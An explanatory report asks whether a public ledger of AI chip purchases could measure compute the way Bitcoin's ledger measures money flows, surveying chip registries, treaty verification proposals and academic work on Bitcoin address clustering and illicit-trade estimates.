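# Could a public ledger of AI compute purchases make compute measurable, as Bitcoin's ledger did for money flows?

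## Compute accounting, Bitcoin's ledger and the idea of a purchase ledger

A purchase ledger for AI compute would be a complete public record of who buys AI chips and who rents time on them from cloud companies. Nobody keeps such a record today. The model is Bitcoin, a digital currency whose network has published every transfer made on it since January 2009. The record contains no names, but anyone can download it, and researchers have used it to measure how money moves between exchanges, shops, gambling sites and criminal markets. AI chips are harder to follow because they are sold under confidential contracts, and the company that owns a chip is often not the one whose models run on it.

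### What compute is, and why people count it

"Compute" means both the computing work an AI system uses and the chip capacity that can supply it. The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Researchers estimate that training, the stage at which a model learns from data, took about 7 × 10⁵ FLOP for the Perceptron, a 1958 neural network, and up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also uses compute.

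Capacity comes from AI chips, which are processors built for large-scale AI work, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Chips differ widely in speed, so a bare count of them means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from a research group that publishes data on the industry, therefore gives capacity in H100-equivalents: the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. A simple product connects capacity to work:

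compute used (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × running time (seconds) × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Ten thousand of them, running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak, would do roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the upper estimate for GPT-4. A sales record can show the number of chips and their speed, but only the operator knows how long they ran and at what share of peak. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, notes that a legal threshold may refer to either total FLOP or processing speed in FLOP per second.

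Governments take an interest in compute largely because it is easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects, big clusters of them draw a lot of power, and very few companies can make them. For these reasons, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) calls compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that an interim rule issued by the US Commerce Department in November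 2026 puts much more scrutiny on sales to third-party data centres abroad. Although an exporter knows which data centre is buying its chips, it may not know who will use them.

Regulators also use training compute to decide which models to scrutinize. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends this as a filter that spares small companies and academics, since only expensive training runs exceed the threshold. It concedes that training compute misses some risks and that better algorithms can reduce the compute a capable model needs. Researchers want to measure compute for other reasons, including forecasting and estimating energy use.

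### Two kinds of compute accounting

Compute accounting means keeping consistent, checkable records of how much compute exists, who holds it and what they use it for. People use the phrase for two tasks that have little in common except the unit of measurement.

One proposal, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is a common standard for recording how much compute a project or company uses. CSET compares this to financial accounting. A firm with accounts at several banks can consolidate them into one set of books under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the standard rules for American company accounts, and investors can then compare those books with another firm's. Compute has no equivalent standard. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each give cloud customers tools for tracking their usage, and many large companies have built internal logs,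 but the formats differ between providers and sometimes between divisions of a single company. CSET wanted standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to develop a shared format with the companies that already keep good logs. It expected the benefits to include easier budgeting, better estimates of environmental impact, and a consistent way to tell when a model has grown large enough to need extra testing.

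The lack of a standard for counting compute matters more once laws set compute thresholds. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities about what to count could create loopholes in such rules, and they propose seven principles for closing them.

The other job is verification, where the person keeping the books may be lying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine two governments that have agreed not to carry out training runs above a certain size. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips are used for. Inspectors check the register, for example by re-running a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose it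 has 10,000 chips, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If inspectors have confirmed uses for 7 million of those, and a forbidden run would need at least a million, the remaining 200,000 are not enough.

That argument fails if the site, or the country, has 20,000 chips and has declared only half of them. So Scher and Thiergart put locating the chips before checking what they do. They prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for hidden data centres, partly because many small sites can now train a model together and partly because so few companies make the chips. A purchase ledger would help most here, by giving a figure for how many chips a party ought to hold that does not depend on the party's own declaration.

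### How Bitcoin records and checks a payment

Bitcoin's designer, who used the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, has never been identified with certainty. *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto's 2008 paper, proposed a way for strangers to pay each other online without a bank. The public ledger is part of that solution, and it is easiest to understand by following a single payment.

Suppose Bob wants to receive bitcoin from Alice. His software generates a private key, a very large random number, and derives a public key from it. It then computes a shorter code from the public key to serve as his address, a pseudonymous account identifier he can give to anyone. Addresses are free to make, and one person or firm may control millions of them.

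Alice's bitcoin is a set of amounts that other people sent to her addresses and that she has not yet spent, rather than a single balance like a bank customer's. Each amount is an output of an earlier transaction. Say one output is worth 5 bitcoin and she owes Bob 3. Her software writes a transaction with an input, which points to that output by its identifier, and two new outputs: 3 bitcoin to Bob's address and 1.999 back to one of her own as change. The remaining 0.001 is a fee. She signs the transaction with her private key. The signature proves that she controls the coins without revealing the key, and because it covers the amounts and the destination, nobody can redirect the payment afterwards.

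Her software sends the transaction to the computers that make up the network, known as nodes. Each node checks that the earlier output exists, that nobody has spent it, and that the signature is valid. It also adds up the inputs and outputs, because the outputs of an ordinary transaction may not exceed its inputs, according to *Block Chain*, part of Bitcoin's developer documentation.

Signatures alone cannot stop Alice from double spending. She could sign one transaction that sends the 5 bitcoin to Bob and another that sends the same 5 to Carol, and both signatures would be valid. Nakamoto counts only the earlier payment, but Bob can be sure that no earlier payment exists only if he can see all payments. A bank can check this for its customers. Bitcoin has no bank, so all payments have to be visible to everyone. The ledger is public because the payment system would fail otherwise, and its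 value to researchers is a by-product.

The network still has to agree on which payment came first. Participants called miners gather new transactions into a block and run its header through a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable fingerprint. They vary a number in the header until the fingerprint falls below a set target. This takes an enormous number of guesses, but anyone can check a winning guess with one calculation. The software adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. Each block also contains the fingerprint of the block before it, so changing an old payment would alter every later fingerprint. A forger would have to redo the guessing from that block onward, faster than the honest miners extend the chain. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has less than a 0.1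 per cent chance of reversing a payment once five further blocks follow it.

New coins enter by one route only. The first transaction in each block creates them and pays them to the miner. The reward began at 50 bitcoin and halves every 210,000 blocks, and it now stands at 3.125. The total can therefore never pass

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21 million.

Anyone with a copy of the ledger can check every signature, input and new coin this way, from the first block to the latest, without permission or inside knowledge. To study payments for *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues downloaded all 231,207 blocks that existed in April 2013, with some 16 million transactions and 12 million public keys, and loaded them into a database. But they noted that customers of the same exchange, a company that trades bitcoin for ordinary money, could pay one another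 inside its own books without creating any entry on the ledger.

### The path of a chip, and what a ledger would record

An AI chip passes through several companies before it is used to train a model. Nvidia designs most AI chips but has no factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's notes to a draft treaty article. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into the same package. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then mount the chips in machines with ordinary processors and networking equipment. The largest buyers of these servers are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting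 out AI chips, also buy them. AI developers come last in the chain, and most AI development takes place on rented chips, according to Sastry and colleagues.

A purchase ledger would record every sale along this path using the same fields: seller, buyer, chip type, quantity, price, date and place. The contents of these fields would change from step to step.

| Step | Seller and buyer | Chip type and quantity | Price | Date and place |
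|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Chip manufacturer to designer | Wafers or dies of a given design | Per wafer | Completion date; factory |
| Chip sale | Designer to server maker | Chip model; number of units | Per chip or board | Shipping date; assembly plant |
| Server sale | Server maker or reseller to cloud company | Server model; chips per server | Per server, with memory and networking | Delivery date; data centre |
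| Cloud contract | Cloud company to AI developer | Chip-hours, or a number of reserved chips | Per hour, or a total commitment | Start and end dates; cloud region |

A single chip can appear in all four rows, so adding the quantities together would count it several times. Bitcoin avoids this problem because each transaction input refers to the exact output it spends. A chip ledger would need a similar link, most likely through serial numbers, to show that the 8,000 chips a cloud company bought in March are the same 8,000 it rented out in June.

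The ledger would also lack some entries for chips that their designers keep. Google designs its own TPUs, pays for their manufacture and installs many of them in its own data centres. For those chips, the ledger would show a fabrication contract and perhaps a cloud contract, but no chip sale. A 2024 study of chip registration by the research organisation Convergence Analysis found that most designers other than Nvidia and AMD sold cloud access to their chips and kept the chips themselves. If a designer uses the capacity for its own models, there is no cloud contract to record either.

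### Earlier proposals for a chip registry

The closest existing idea to a purchase ledger is a chip registry, a record of which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Its simplest form is stock-and-flow accounting. Whoever possesses a regulated chip declares it to a regulator under its unique number, updates the declaration as soon as the chip moves, and faces a penalty for concealing a transfer. Similar accounts already exist for fissile nuclear material, firearms and cars.

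*OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international non-profit to run such a register, traces the need for it to earlier work by Shavit and Baker. Shavit designed a system for checking large training runs from snapshots of the chips' work. The system required a directory of chip owners, since a developer could otherwise leave some of its chips unreported. Baker, who studied nuclear arms control, described how inspectors might use similar methods to verify a country's AI chip accounts.

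In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues described an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a cutting-edge chip. Auditors would search the resulting ledger for chips that had been diverted from their declared route. The factory might mark each chip with a physical identifier. They thought secretly produced, untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art were unlikely, because advanced chip factories are so difficult to build. They also acknowledged that ownership data is incomplete, and suggested that cloud providers verify their customers' identities and report very large usage.

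Convergence Analysis worked out an American version of the register, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would keep. Registering new chips looked easy, since Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end chips. Tracking them afterwards looked much harder, because American law had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. Convergence Analysis also expected allies to object if the United States tried.

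Registries became a standard part of treaty proposals in 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give each state-of-the-art chip a unique ID and have large compute providers notify the US government of big data centres and big cloud jobs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require chipmakers to send production volumes, specifications and sales records to an international body, whose inspectors would compare them with factory logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchase data. It also suggests blockchain-based serial numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the strictest of these proposals, is a draft treaty covering any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000. Such clusters would have to be in declared facilities open to inspection,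 and governments would give the treaty body at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that states could use to check one another's compliance.

Except in *OHGOOD*, all these reports would go to a regulator, a treaty body or another government, not the public. Secrecy appeals because, as Sastry and colleagues wrote about reports of compute usage, the data would be commercially and strategically sensitive, and whoever collected it would become a target for spies. *OHGOOD* proposes publishing the register by default, arguing that openness leaves fewer places to hide chips and builds trust, and it notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. Even that register would only show who holds or rents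 chips, whereas a purchase ledger would also show what they paid.

### Five tests for a purchase ledger

A public ledger of compute purchases could be incomplete, because a chip works whether or not its sale is recorded. A Bitcoin payment has no effect until it reaches the ledger, so the payee will insist on an entry. Most companies that buy and sell chips would have no such reason to record their transactions unless a law required it.

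A purchase ledger can't verify its own entries the way Bitcoin's can. Bitcoin nodes can reject an invalid payment by calculation alone, because bitcoins exist only as ledger entries. An entry for 10,000 H100s delivered to a warehouse could carry valid signatures from both seller and buyer even if the warehouse were empty, so a person or device has to check the chips themselves.

A purchase ledger might not show who uses the compute. An invoice includes a name, unlike a Bitcoin address, whose owner researchers have to work out. But that name may belong to a reseller or a shell company two contracts removed from the real user.

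A ledger of chip purchases would also measure compute less directly than Bitcoin's ledger measures money flows. A bitcoin payment is itself a money flow, but a chip is bought before it does any of the buyer's computing. It may spend the next four years training models, answering customers' questions or sitting idle, and the invoice will look the same in each case.

The last question is whether anyone can publish the record. Nakamoto protected the privacy of Bitcoin's users by leaving their names out, and compared the result to a stock exchange's tape, which shows the time and size of each trade but not the parties. A compute ledger without the parties could still show how many chips the world has bought, but not who holds them. Export officials and treaty inspectors most want to know who holds the chips, and many buyers would rather keep that private.

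## What researchers measured on Bitcoin's public ledger

Bitcoin's ledger doesn't record names, so measuring payments between people or businesses requires first working out who the parties are. Researchers group the addresses that one party appears to control (clustering), then try to put a real name to at least one address in each group (attribution). Meiklejohn and colleagues did both in 2013, using two clustering rules. Two larger studies, one of illegal trade and one of the whole Bitcoin market, later reused the more cautious rule.

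### Grouping addresses

Suppose Alice has 2 bitcoin at address A1 and 4 at address A2, and owes a shop 5. Neither amount is enough, so her software spends both in one transaction:

| Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|
| A1: 2 bitcoin | S, the shop's address: 5 bitcoin |
| A2: 4 bitcoin | A3, a new address: 0.999 bitcoin |

The missing 0.001 is the miner's fee. An observer sees four addresses and the amounts, and nothing about Alice.

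The cautious rule links addresses that appear as inputs to the same transaction. Spending from A1 and A2 requires the private keys to both, and people rarely share private keys, so the observer concludes that one party controls both addresses. If A2 later appears as an input beside A4, the observer concludes that the same party controls A4 too. Researchers used this rule before 2013. Meiklejohn and colleagues applied it to their 12 million addresses and got about 5.6 million clusters, not counting addresses that had never spent anything.

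The input rule cannot link A3 to an owner because A3 has only received money. Meiklejohn and colleagues developed a rule about change for such cases. Wallet software commonly creates a new address for change and never uses it again, whereas a shop's address has often received payments before. So if exactly one output address has never appeared on the ledger before, the observer treats it as the change address and assigns it to the payer. Here S has received payments from earlier customers and A3 is new, so the observer assigns A3 to the same owner as A1 and A2. The observer makes no guess if both output addresses are new, if some of the money returns to an input address, or if the transaction creates new coins. The change rule is riskier than the input rule because it depends on how wallet software behaves, which can change, and not on how Bitcoin itself works.

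The first serious attempt to use change addresses to group Bitcoin addresses by owner went wrong. The team checked whether supposed one-time change addresses later received money again, and after some adjustments only 0.17 per cent did. Yet one of the resulting clusters contained 1.6 million addresses, including those of the exchange Mt. Gox, the wallet service Instawallet, the payment processor BitPay and Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs. The team had dealt with these businesses and knew that different people ran them.

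Checking the links by hand, they found that people sometimes reused a change address. Suppose Alice's software sends the change from her next purchase to A3 again, and the shop gives her an address it has never used. A3 is now old and the shop's address is new, so the rule wrongly labels the shop's address as Alice's change and merges the shop with Alice. An address that had once been both input and change in the same payment could cause the same error later. A single wrong link joins everything Alice controls to everything the shop controls, so very few wrong links can chain large businesses together. The team stopped labelling change in both situations and removed a handful of other bad links in which they could find no pattern. That left about 3.4 million clusters.

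### Naming the clusters

To link Bitcoin addresses to names, Meiklejohn and colleagues used services as customers. They opened accounts at 18 exchanges and 10 wallet services, used eight more exchanges that offered only one-time conversions, gambled, deposited money at Silk Road, and bought coffee and a used CD. They also joined 11 mining pools, whose members share rewards, and mined until each pool paid them. They tried four services that promised to return coins with no visible link to the ones sent. One of these stole the money, and another twice sent the team its own coins back.

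Since the team knew its own side of each deal, it could label the address on the other side. These 344 transactions produced 1,070 hand-tagged addresses. The researchers also gathered more than 5,000 labels that people had posted on websites and forums, often for their own addresses, but trusted them less. A name for one address applies to its whole cluster, so the team could name 2,197 clusters containing more than 1.8 million addresses.

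That is only about 15 per cent of the addresses that existed then, but it included many of the busiest businesses. The services they had tagged took in between 20 and 40 per cent of all the value received on the network over the previous year and a half. One betting site, Satoshi Dice, accounted for about 60 per cent of Bitcoin's daily activity. Addresses that had never spent any bitcoin held 64 per cent of the total.

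Named clusters also let researchers follow a particular sum of money. One address, which Bitcoin users widely linked to Silk Road, took in 613,326 bitcoin during eight months of 2012 and at its peak held 5 per cent of all the bitcoin in existence. After its owner emptied it, Meiklejohn and colleagues followed the last 158,336 bitcoin along three "peeling chains". In a peeling chain, the owner of a large sum makes a small payment, sends the remainder to a new change address, and repeats the process from there, perhaps hundreds of times. The team followed 100 payments along each chain, and 54 of the 300 went to exchanges. The ledger did not show whose accounts received those payments, but the exchanges could identify the owners to an agency with subpoena power.

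### Money that never changed hands

The volume of bitcoin moving on the ledger is far larger than the amount people pay each other. Deepbit, the most active mining pool in the 2013 data, received more than 80 per cent of its incoming value from itself, as change. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, tried to remove such self-transfers from the volume of the whole ledger, which by June 2021 contained 652 million transactions and 896 million addresses.

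In their example, an address has received 5, 7 and 10 bitcoin, and its owner wants to pay someone 8. Bitcoin only lets people spend earlier receipts whole, so the owner might spend the 10 and take back 2, or spend all three and take back 14. The ledger then records 10 or 22 bitcoin moving, though the payment is 8 either way. Peeling chains inflate the total much more. Someone who starts with 100 bitcoin and makes ten payments of 1, each from the change left by the last, moves 100, then 99, and so on down to 91, which adds up to 955 bitcoin of recorded volume for 10 bitcoin of payments.

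Makarov and Schoar started from the clusters that the shared-input rule produces and discarded all movements within a cluster. They then looked for clusters that only passed money along. If a cluster had one incoming and one outgoing transaction less than a week apart and kept nothing, they deleted it and recorded the money as going straight from the original sender to the final recipient. There were 256 million of these, and they carried 53 per cent of all volume. Another 34 million short-lived clusters had several senders or recipients, so the money had to be divided up:

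volume from sender *j* to recipient *i* = (amount *j* sent in ÷ total sent in) × amount *i* received

If one party puts in 3 bitcoin and another puts in 1, and 2 of the 4 go on to a shop, the formula assigns 1.5 to the first party and 0.5 to the second. This split is a convention, since nobody observed whose coins the shop got.

After this filtering, only 10 per cent of the recorded volume was left. In a later version of the paper, the researchers compared the other 90 per cent to someone moving cash from one pocket to another. The filter must also mistake some genuine users' addresses for pass-through addresses. If a customer buys bitcoin from an exchange on Monday and spends all of it at a shop on Friday, the filter would merge the two transactions into one transfer from the exchange to the shop. This error affects the total less than it affects the exchanges' share of it.

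To work out what the remaining volume was for, Makarov and Schoar identified entities on the ledger using labels from websites and forums and a commercial database, Bitfury's Crystal Blockchain, whose main customers are companies checking for money laundering. This gave them 1,043 named entities, including 393 exchanges, 227 ransomware attackers, 151 darknet markets and other illegal services, and 86 gambling sites. They found that exchanges and similar businesses accounted for 75 per cent of real volume from 2015 onwards, and concluded that people used Bitcoin mostly for trading and speculation.

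Part of that 75 per cent is inferred from how clusters of addresses behaved. Known exchanges received about 40 per cent of real volume, and another 20 per cent went to unnamed clusters that behaved like exchanges or trading desks. A typical exchange gets 52 per cent of its incoming bitcoin from other exchanges and sends 53 per cent of its outgoing bitcoin to them, compared with 29 and 21 per cent for a typical gambling site. Makarov and Schoar therefore examined the 10,000 largest unnamed clusters and selected the 4,507 that either got more than half their inflow from exchanges and sent more than 40 per cent of their outflow to them, or received regular payments from miners. Most of the remaining exchange-related volume flowed from the known exchanges and exchange-like clusters to unidentified addresses. The 75 per cent figure covers only transfers on the ledger, so it leaves out trades between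 customers inside an exchange.

### Who holds the coins

Several websites rank Bitcoin addresses by balance. At the end of 2020, the 2,258 addresses with at least 1,000 bitcoin each held a total of 7.9 million, almost half of the supply. Many of these addresses belong to exchanges, which hold bitcoin for their customers, so the figure does not mean that about two thousand people owned half of all bitcoin. An exchange pools its customers' deposits and keeps most of them in a "cold wallet", a few addresses whose keys it stores on devices with no internet connection. The cold wallet of Binance, one of the largest exchanges, held about 300,000 bitcoin in June 2021. The ledger does not show how many customers owned them or how much each one had.

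Cold wallets are hard to recognise because they rarely spend, and the shared-input rule only works on addresses that spend together. Makarov and Schoar therefore traced each large balance to its source. The third-richest address had received all its money from one unnamed cluster that dealt mainly with big exchanges, and had also sent money back to that cluster, so they judged it to be the cluster's cold wallet. By this method they assigned 1,154 of the rich addresses to intermediaries and 1,013 to individuals.

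The researchers attributed 5.5 million bitcoin to intermediaries and 8.5 million to individuals. The figure for individuals includes every unnamed cluster that held between 1 and 1,000 bitcoin and made no transactions in 2020. They required a year of inactivity to exclude businesses, but this rule also includes coins whose owners have lost the keys and excludes people who were using their bitcoin. About 18.6 million coins existed at the time, according to Bitcoin's issue schedule, so more than 4 million fall into neither group.

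The top 1,000 individual clusters held about 3 million bitcoin. Ownership may be more concentrated than that, because one person can use many unconnected addresses. Nakamoto is thought to have mined more than a million bitcoin in the early days, spread over about 20,000 addresses, and Makarov and Schoar counted each address as a separate person. The number of addresses can be higher or lower than the number of owners.

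### The dispute over illegal trade

Researchers disagree most about crime. Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, estimated that illegal activity made up 46 per cent of bitcoin transactions between 2009 and April 2017, and was worth around $76 billion a year by the end of that period. Makarov and Schoar put illegal transactions, scams and gambling together at less than 3 per cent of volume. Both teams used the same public record and grouped addresses that were inputs to the same transaction.

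Foley and colleagues wanted to measure payments for goods and services. They split each transaction into payments from one sender to one receiver, 815 million in all, and removed the ones that were not trade: mining rewards and fees, transfers involving known exchanges, change, and anything worth less than a dollar. About 303 million payments remained. They then compiled a list of users with known links to illegal trade. They identified 1,016 from court records and news reports of police seizures, another 448 from posts on darknet forums, and more than 6 million who had sent bitcoin to, or received it from, one of 17 darknet markets.

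These known users accounted for 32 per cent of the payments and 13 per cent of their dollar value. To estimate how many others there were, Foley and colleagues used two methods. One looks at who trades with whom. It starts with the known users in an illegal group and everyone else in a legal group, then moves anyone who trades disproportionately with the opposite group, and repeats this until nobody moves. The other looks at how users behave, including whether they try to hide their transactions, and allows for the fact that some offenders are easier to detect than others. If *I* is the probability that a user is involved in illegal trade and *D* the probability that such a user gets detected, then

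probability that the user is on the known list = *I* × *D*

For example, 5 per cent of a certain type of user would be on the list if a quarter broke the law and a fifth of those got caught, or if half broke the law and a tenth of those got caught. To separate the two cases, the model needs facts that affect only the chance of breaking the law or only the chance of being caught. One such fact is whether a user joined before the FBI first seized Silk Road's bitcoin in October 2013, which should affect only the chance of being caught.

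The two methods gave similar results, 45.7 and 46.7 per cent of transactions, and Foley and colleagues treat this as strong support for the estimate. However, both methods start from the same list of known users and the same filtered payments, so an error in the list or the filtering would affect both results equally.

The headline figures differ in almost every choice the researchers made:

| | Foley and colleagues | Makarov and Schoar |
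|---|---|---|
| Period | 2009 to April 2017 | 2015 to mid-2021 |
| What the share measures | Number of payments | Amount of bitcoin |
| Transfers involving exchanges | Removed | Included |
| Short-lived pass-through addresses | Counted as users | Removed |
| Who counts | Known users, plus others the models classify as illegal | Identified illegal services and scammers, plus gambling sites |
| Result | 46% | Under 3% |

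Payment size explains some of the gap. Illegal payments tend to be small, so Foley and colleagues found an illegal share of only 23 per cent by dollar value. The treatment of exchanges explains more. Of every 100 bitcoin of real volume in Makarov and Schoar's data, about 75 are linked to exchanges and at most 3 to crime and gambling. If the 75 are excluded, as Foley's team did with exchanges, the 3 become 12 per cent of the remainder. That is close to the 13 per cent of value that Foley's team found for known users before any extrapolation. The match is partly luck, because the periods differ and the 3 per cent includes gambling, but it suggests that the main disagreement is over the extrapolation from 13 to 23 per cent.

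Makarov and Schoar object that this step counts the same money repeatedly. If a drug dealer moves $1,000 of bitcoin through ten fresh addresses before selling it on an exchange, each address has dealt only with the dealer or with another of the ten. The network method therefore classifies all ten as illegal users and counts $10,000 of illegal trade. A transfer between two addresses of the same person looks like a payment whenever the clustering fails to join them, which inflates the measured volume. Foley's team knew that their clustering often missed such links, but they thought this would distort the number of users much more than the volume of trade.

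The lower figure can miss illegal trade because it includes only services that someone has already identified. A drug sale between two private individuals would appear as a transfer between unknown parties. Foley and colleagues extrapolated because they judged that even a thorough search for known illegal users finds only part of the illegal activity. Makarov and Schoar acknowledge that an exact comparison is difficult because they could name many more entities. Their criticism is a good reason not to read 46 per cent as the criminal share of the money, but it doesn't show how much illegal trade went unlabelled.

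Researchers must also choose how far to follow tainted money, and that choice can change the result enormously. Hydra Market, a large darknet market, received 147,620 bitcoin between the start of 2020 and June 2021. In that period, the exchange Coinbase had direct dealings with Hydra worth only 322 bitcoin, but it also received 218,000 bitcoin from clusters that had dealt with Hydra. Much of that 218,000 must have come from elsewhere, because it is more than Hydra received in total.

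Later estimates have supported the low figure. In the revised *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2022), Makarov and Schoar put the combined share of crime, scams and gambling at about 4 per cent in 2015 and less than 0.4 per cent by mid-2021. The dollar value of illegal trade still rose, because bitcoin became more expensive. For 2020 they counted about $1.6 billion going to darknet markets and services, $550 million to scams and $16 million in identified ransom payments.

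CoinDesk's *Republican Senator Highlights Bitcoin's Battle in Shedding Criminal Baggage* reports that blockchain-analysis firms disputed the academic estimate when a US senator quoted it in 2021. Chainalysis, the largest of these firms, put cryptocurrency crime at 1 per cent of transactions in 2020, or $10 billion. Elliptic found less than 1 per cent for bitcoin, according to The Block's *Illicit bitcoin transactions remain below 1% of the total amount, says Elliptic*. The Bitcoin broker River cites a Chainalysis figure of below 0.1 per cent for 2025 in *Is bitcoin used for crime?*, but warns that such numbers are rough because it is hard to tag wallets and verify who is behind them. The low estimates also differ in dollar amounts. Chainalysis's $10 billion for 2020 is more than four times what Makarov and Schoar counted for markets, scams and ransoms, although it covers other cryptocurrencies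 as well.

### What the researchers had to add

All these researchers started from the same amounts, times and addresses. To measure flows between real parties, they had to add labels from purchases, court records and forums, filter out money that stayed with its owner, and, for the broadest coverage, use a commercial database. Coverage depended heavily on the source of the labels. WalletExplorer, the free service that Foley's team used to identify exchanges and darknet markets, lists fewer than 280 entities, and Makarov and Schoar found its information on several of the largest exchanges missing or incomplete. Foley's team could even have counted an unlabeled exchange as a known illegal user if its customers paid a darknet market directly from their accounts.

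*Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) tested how much such differences matter by running competing methods with the same tool. Some methods produced huge overestimates, although researchers had generally assumed that estimates of criminal revenue were too low because nobody knows all of a criminal's addresses. Missing addresses were still a serious problem, even though the payments themselves were on the public ledger. For DeadBolt, a ransomware operation that attacks servers, a wider search for payment addresses raised the estimated revenue to $2.47 million, 39 times the roughly $63,000 estimated from two popular internet scanning services.

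Makarov and Schoar also used the ledger to measure computing capacity. Mining pools pay their members in proportion to the computing work they contribute, so the researchers could infer each miner's size from the payments. They inferred miners' locations from the exchanges that received their rewards, assuming that people mostly use exchanges from their own region. They estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of capacity was in China between 2015 and mid-2017.

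The researchers could check the assumption against a real event. In April 2021, Chinese authorities cut the power in part of Xinjiang after a coal mine flooded, and 804 of the miners being tracked lost more than half their income. These miners had mostly used exchanges with Chinese origins, as the method predicted, along with the international exchange Binance. The ledger provided a measure of computing work because Bitcoin pays miners for that work and records the payments. Selling an AI chip creates no such record of how the chip is later used.

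## How accurate Bitcoin tracing is, and what the ledger misses

Bitcoin's ledger alone doesn't show whether researchers have correctly grouped addresses by owner. To check, they need a list of addresses whose owner they know from another source, but criminals and honest businesses both keep such lists private. A few have become available through a software flaw, police seizures, and reports that the law requires crypto companies in Europe to make.

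### Early tests of clustering

In 2015, a flaw in a lightweight Bitcoin program exposed which addresses belonged to each of 37,585 wallets. Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues report in *How to Peel a Million* that the shared-input rule alone could link, on average, more than 69 per cent of a wallet's addresses.

In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2021) built a much larger test set by using later transactions to check earlier ones. When Alice paid the shop from A1 and A2, an observer could only guess that A3 was her change address. If she later spends A3 together with A1, the shared-input rule shows that A3 was hers. Möser and Narayanan found 53 million such transactions and discarded 18 million, mostly payments whose change address an observer could have identified at the time. The remaining 35.26 million made up about 5 per cent of all Bitcoin transactions.

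They then tried 26 rules of thumb for spotting change, such as assuming that a round amount is the payment and an odd amount the change. Most of the rules seldom picked the wrong output, but they found the right one in only 10 to 30 per cent of cases, and their success varied as wallet software changed. A machine-learning model that combined the rules found twice as many change outputs as a simple vote among them. Applying its predictions to the whole ledger still merged unrelated businesses, as had happened to Meiklejohn's team, until Möser and Narayanan blocked certain merges. They also repeated two common measurements, the flow of money from darknet markets to exchanges and the speed at which bitcoin circulates. Studies that don't fully account for clustering would get these wrong by at least 11 to 14 per cent. The real error could be larger, because the test set depends on the shared-input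 rule and under-represents people who avoid reusing addresses.

Bitcoin users can deliberately defeat the shared-input rule with a CoinJoin, a transaction that several people build together. Ten people might each put in 1 bitcoin and take 1 out at a new address. Each person signs for their own input, so nobody shares a private key, but the rule treats all ten as one person. Kappos and colleagues trained a classifier to tell such false clusters from real ones, and it was right 89 per cent of the time on a set of 60 false clusters and 60 real ones. Chainalysis supplied the examples and had checked by hand which clusters were real, usually by asking the service concerned.

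### Chainalysis against the records of seized services

*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested the data that Chainalysis sells to police and banks against the true records of three services that police had seized: BestMixer, which mixed customers' coins to hide where they came from, and the darknet markets Hansa and Wall Street Market. The researchers first interviewed investigators about how they trace money. They then checked which addresses in Chainalysis's data matched the records, how much of the money flow matched, and what role each address played in the service.

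Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, gives the results by service:

| Service | Share of addresses found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

When Chainalysis identified an address's owner, it was almost always right, but it missed three-quarters of BestMixer's addresses. Lubbertsen and colleagues call Chainalysis's data a reliable lower bound.

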